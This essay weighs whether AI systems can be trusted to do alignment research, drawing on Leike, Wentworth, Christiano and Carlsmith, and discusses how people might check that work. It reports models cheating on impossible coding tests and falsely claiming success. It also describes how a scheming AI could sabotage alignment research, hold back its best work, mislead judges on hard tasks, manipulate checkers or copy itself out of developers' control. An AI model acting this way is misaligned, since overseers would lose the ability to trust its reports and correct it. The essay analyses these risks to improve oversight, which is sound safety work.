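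Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gave everyday examples of claim (a), that checking is easier than producing. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and a buyer can pick the phone she prefers without being able to build one. He thinks checking is also easier in academic research, including alignment research, and told 80,000 Hours that this was one reason for his optimism. He accepts some exceptions, such as codes that are easier to use than to break.

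Leike sorts tasks by how much help a judge needs. People can judge level-one work unaided. They can judge level-two work with help from an assistant whose own work they can judge unaided. For example, a person can't find every bug in a large codebase but can confirm one that an assistant points out. Alignment research would be at level two if people could confirm its flaws once somebody pointed them out, and Leike thinks such research would make a great deal of progress.

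It leaves out obfuscated arguments, whose flaws nobody can point to. Somebody also has to know which level a task is on. Leike worries that a model might identify a task's level more accurately than its trainers do, and learn that it can get away with anything on tasks they can't really judge.

In his view, people can reject some good proposals, because the AI system can write more, but they must hardly ever accept a bad one. How strict they have to be depends on how rare good proposals are. Suppose 1 in 100 is good, and Judy accepts 30% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, she accepts 30 good ones and 99 bad ones, and a longer list wouldn't improve that ratio. For 95% of the proposals she accepts to be good, she can accept only about one in 6,000 of the bad ones.

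Wentworth thinks that only a tiny fraction of the ten-page proposals that would convince a reviewer describe something that works, because being right is a demanding extra condition. Another commenter illustrated this with made-up numbers. If $2^{200}$ possible texts look promising and $2^{100}$ of them are correct, a promising text picked at random is correct with probability $2^{-100}$.

Christiano replied that this argument would apply equally to proposals written by people, and we don't think that nearly all convincing human research is wrong. Wentworth answered that a person can observe her own thinking and show colleagues how she reached her conclusion, while an AI system could more easily fake that reasoning. The counting argument doesn't settle much, because neither people nor AI models pick promising texts at random. How likely a convincing text is to be true depends on how strongly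 the process that produced it favours true texts.

Christiano thinks that recognizing good work is much easier than producing it in mathematics, physics and computer science, but not much easier in fields where everything rests on complicated judgments. He puts alignment somewhere in the middle, with large differences between kinds of alignment research. He also expects people to become better judges by doing a lot of alignment research themselves, because otherwise they may not know what progress looks like.

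The history of encryption supports both sides. One commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning how to recognize a good cipher, such as by discovering the attacks it has to withstand. Christiano still had no doubt that recognizing a good cipher is easier than inventing one. Both can be right, because checking a new design is comparatively easy once a field knows which attacks to look for, but a judge working before those attacks were discovered would have approved bad designs. Alignment research seems closer to that earlier stage.

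### Faults that buyers don't notice

Wentworth bases his pessimism largely on ordinary products, like the desk chair that slowly hurt his neck. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he also mentions his long dispute with Christiano about single-hose portable air conditioners. These blow hot air out of the window, which draws warm outside air into the house. An owner standing in front of the machine feels cold air and may never notice the warm air leaking in.

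He expects AI alignment work to have hidden faults, as most of the goods in his house do, because people who delegate a task often don't know what they want or what to pay attention to. Someone who hires a contractor to write part of an app, for example, has to check that the code does what she wants and has no security holes. Formal verification can help in principle, but stating precisely what she wants may take as much work as writing the code.

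Sometimes people can't judge a piece of work even after seeing the outcome. Wentworth imagines a hundred workers who each build one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is faulty. When the product fails at launch, the worker who made one of the connectors still can't tell whether he did his job properly, because finding the faulty part would be a large project in itself.

One commenter had the opposite experience. When he learned more about popular products, he mostly discovered clever ideas he hadn't known about. Nobody in the discussion had investigated a random sample of household goods, which Wentworth agrees would be a fair but costly test. The examples establish that serious faults can survive for years in products that millions of people use, but not how common such faults are.

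### Is it enough that checking is easier than producing?

As with the chair, the main reply to Wentworth is that hidden faults show that checking can be hard, but not that it is harder than producing. If we assume that claim (a) is true of alignment research, the next question is whether the plan would work.

If a project takes people 80 days to produce and 20 days to check, an AI system that produces the same work instantly cuts the total from 100 days to 20. The project can't go more than five times as fast unless checking speeds up too.

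The commenter who replied thinks delegating makes sense no matter how hard it is to check the AI's work. Suppose developers have AI systems twice as smart as people and need to align systems four times as smart as people. If they have failed to align the first systems, more research by people alone probably won't change much. If they have succeeded, they are better off with those systems' help.

This is persuasive if, as the commenter assumes, AI progress continues at the same pace whatever anyone does. But developers also have to know which of the two cases they are in. If they wrongly believe their current systems are aligned, they may trust bad research and build the next generation when they could have waited.

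Leike also argues that if people can't recognize good alignment research, human researchers couldn't convince anyone that their own solutions work either. This is a good argument against relying only on human research, but it doesn't show that delegation is safe. Human colleagues are usually trying to get the right answer, and we have long experience of the mistakes they make, but we can't yet assume either of these things about an AI system.

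Claim (a) is therefore not enough, because the plan also needs a limit on how often people approve research that is wrong. Wentworth's examples suggest that people can approve wrong research too often even when (a) holds. His argument needs only one fault that people can't find and wouldn't survive, and he suggests several candidates, such as a system that is strategically deceptive or that will build another AI system. He thinks delegation has a significant chance of working, but doesn't expect it to.

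### Judging the work and judging its author

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), distinguishes two ways of evaluating research. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, we can read it and try to understand its claims, which he calls output-focused evaluation. Or we can look into its peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it, which he calls process-focused evaluation.

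Most real judgments mix the two. When a suspect gives the police a detailed and consistent alibi, they believe it partly because he probably couldn't invent one that good. If he were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a code review might catch all of an employee's innocent mistakes but miss bugs she hid on purpose. The review may still be good enough if her manager has reason to think she isn't hiding any.

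With an AI system, people could learn about the process by testing how its behaviour carries over to harder tasks. If they can judge physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train the system on problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2. The result is some evidence of how it would do at difficulty 3. They could also try to examine the system's internal workings for signs of deception.

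Results on impossible coding tasks give some reason for caution. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures from 2026 showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can easily catch this when they know a task is impossible, but they usually don't know whether a research problem can be solved.

### Numbers, experiments and just thinking about it

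How far people can rely on the output depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith distinguishes three:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | Whether a measured quantity improved | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Studying models that somebody deliberately trained to misbehave |
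| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing about it | Working out how future systems could become dangerous |

AI systems can already do some work of the first kind. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had worked on ten alignment failures, such as deception and flattery, by repeatedly proposing ways to train smaller models and testing the results on public benchmarks. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. On deception it closed 85% on average, while six experienced human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours Claude because the researchers couldn't test and improve their proposals.

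Claude's best methods also worked on tests it hadn't seen during the research. In another trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap. The version that Anthropic released closed 72%. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

People could see which methods scored best without following Claude's reasoning. But scores on a deception benchmark don't show whether it measures the deception that matters. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests are only proxies for how models behave in the real world, and that some failures may be too rare or too new to have benchmarks. Deciding how much the scores show about a model's safety is conceptual research.

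Carlsmith calls research conceptual if no experiment or formal method can test it before people have to rely on it. By this definition, Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, even though it changed basic concepts, because people could test its predictions. A theory about what a superintelligence would do also makes predictions, but we might not want to test them.

Without outside tests, people can only argue, and the record of argument alone isn't encouraging. Carlsmith thinks philosophers and political thinkers have made progress but still disagree much more widely and persistently than physicists or biologists do. Physicists have also been wrong for long periods. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, which nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves until experiments and a better theory corrected them. If people are wrong about a dangerous AI system,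 they might find out only after deploying it.

The final safety estimate is particularly hard to check, because people have to combine many results that may share a hidden weakness. Suppose Judy thinks the next AI agent is as likely to be scheming as not. She then reads ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become $2^{10}$ to 1, so the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

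Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that if the theory is wrong, they provide no evidence at all. If Judy still gives a 10% chance that it is wrong after reading them, the chance that the agent is scheming is about

$$0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.001 \approx 5\%.$$

That is fifty times as high, even if none of the papers contains a mistake. Judy could check every paper correctly and still reach a badly overconfident conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and the other protocols for scalable oversight don't yet have a satisfactory way to combine uncertain results that depend on each other.

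Leike agrees that this kind of judgment is a weakness. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he reports that his team spent much of 2025 working on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success, and made little progress. But he doesn't think this has to stop the plan. Researchers can measure progress in many areas of alignment, and decisions that require research taste take up only a small part of their time. He also expects them to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level AI researcher, because alignment is their own field.

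A commenter objected that the work involves small judgments throughout, such as what to plot or which result to mention, and that copies of one model will tend to get them wrong in the same way. Leike agreed that shared errors are a concern, but expected people to notice them while they still review the important results. He thought most of the small judgments don't matter much.

Leike is probably right about most of them. But time is a bad measure of importance here, since deciding that a set of experiments shows a system to be safe might take an afternoon. Training also makes the remaining errors harder to notice. Bowkis and colleagues expect models trained on human approval to make mostly the mistakes that reviewers miss. Wen and colleagues found this with much smaller models.

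### Starting with the research that people can test

Carlsmith suggests first automating the research that can be tested, then using it to get better at checking the rest. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on debate, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and how a model's behaviour carries over to new tasks. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher without major conceptual advances that nobody can test, though he thinks some such advances will be necessary later.

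The order makes sense, but experiments on checking need cases where somebody knows the right answer, and those are scarce in philosophy or forecasting. Leike describes a partial solution, which he credits to a colleague:

1. Take a real question and an AI model's answer to it.
2. Have a person or a model insert a subtle flaw into a copy of the answer.
3. Show each judge either the original or the flawed copy, and give some of the judges an AI assistant.
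4. Measure how often the judges find the flaw with and without the assistant.

Nobody has to know whether the original answer was right, since the copy with the inserted flaw is worse either way. An audience member pointed out that judges might learn to recognize signs of editing instead of the flaw. Inserted flaws may also be easier to find than a model's own mistakes. And the method can't test whether judges would notice a mistake that nobody knows how to make on purpose, such as a wrong assumption shared by the whole field.

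### If the AI is trying to deceive

Most of this assumes that the AI system makes mistakes but doesn't want people to reach the wrong conclusion. Deliberate deception would change the problem in four ways, according to Carlsmith:

- People could learn less from other fields, because a scheming system might do honest work in biology and sabotage alignment research.
- They would need stricter checks, since the system would choose its errors to do damage and to escape notice.
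- The system could hold back its best work. A judge who can tell good research from bad may not know that the system could have done better.
- It might also do other dangerous things, such as copying itself out of the developer's control or manipulating the people who check its work.

Evidence about the process becomes much weaker too. A scheming system can behave well on problems of difficulty 1 and 2 because people can judge those, and then mislead people on problems of difficulty 3.

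Carlsmith sees three ways forward. Early AI systems that do research might not scheme, which he found plausible in 2025 if they resembled the models of that time. Developers might detect the scheming and train it away. Or they might get useful research out of a scheming system, which he finds frightening and would accept only as a temporary measure. In that last case, developers couldn't trust the system, so they would have to judge its work by the output alone. This assumes claim (c), that a weak judge can check a stronger and possibly dishonest expert. Such checking is most realistic for formal proofs and experiments that people can repeat, and least realistic for conceptual work.

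### Does human checking already limit what people get from AI?

Science offers an early test because scientists already use AI heavily. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Many said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. They also reported substantial demand for ways to verify AI output. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), scientists spend some of the time they save checking the AI's work.

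These are scientists' own estimates, and researchers from Google led the study. The backlog also measures something slightly different from Judy's problem. A biologist with ten promising drug candidates and enough laboratory time for two may have no trouble judging arguments but still need more experiments. Codreanu told Gamble (2026) something related in an interview in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, which is that discovery still depends on kinds of tasks that AI may not yet be very good at.

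*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its answer. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more expertise. They may have checked the other two-thirds of the answers in the laboratory or against a paper. We would most like to know how many wrong answers scientists accepted, but neither study measured this.

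Other recent work offers expert opinion. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders and policymakers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Verifier's law predicts such a gap, but it is hard to measure, because when an answer to an open-ended task seems bad, we may not be able to tell whether it is bad or we have failed to appreciate it.

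Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn the idea of scarce checking into an economic model. One cost in it is that of automating a task, which falls quickly as computing gets cheaper. The other is the cost for a person to verify the result, which human time and experience limit. The two costs divide all work into four zones:

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
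|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In the model, the runaway risk zone grows because automation gets cheaper faster than checking does. A company can profit from using unchecked work, while other people bear part of the harm if the work is bad. Automation may also reduce the number of people able to check AI work, because people become experts partly by doing routine work, and a company that automates its junior jobs trains fewer of them. Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when both share blind spots.

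All this follows from the model's assumptions, without any measurements of what checking costs. The most important assumption is that this cost can't fall nearly as fast as the cost of producing. That seems reasonable for a doctor's judgment or a safety assessment, but it was wrong for the Riemann hypothesis, where Lean replaced years of reading with a day of computing. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in better tools for checking. People had to build such a tool for proofs only once, and it now works for every theorem that somebody can state formally. Nobody knows how to build one that checks whether ten experiments show that an AI system is safe enough to deploy.
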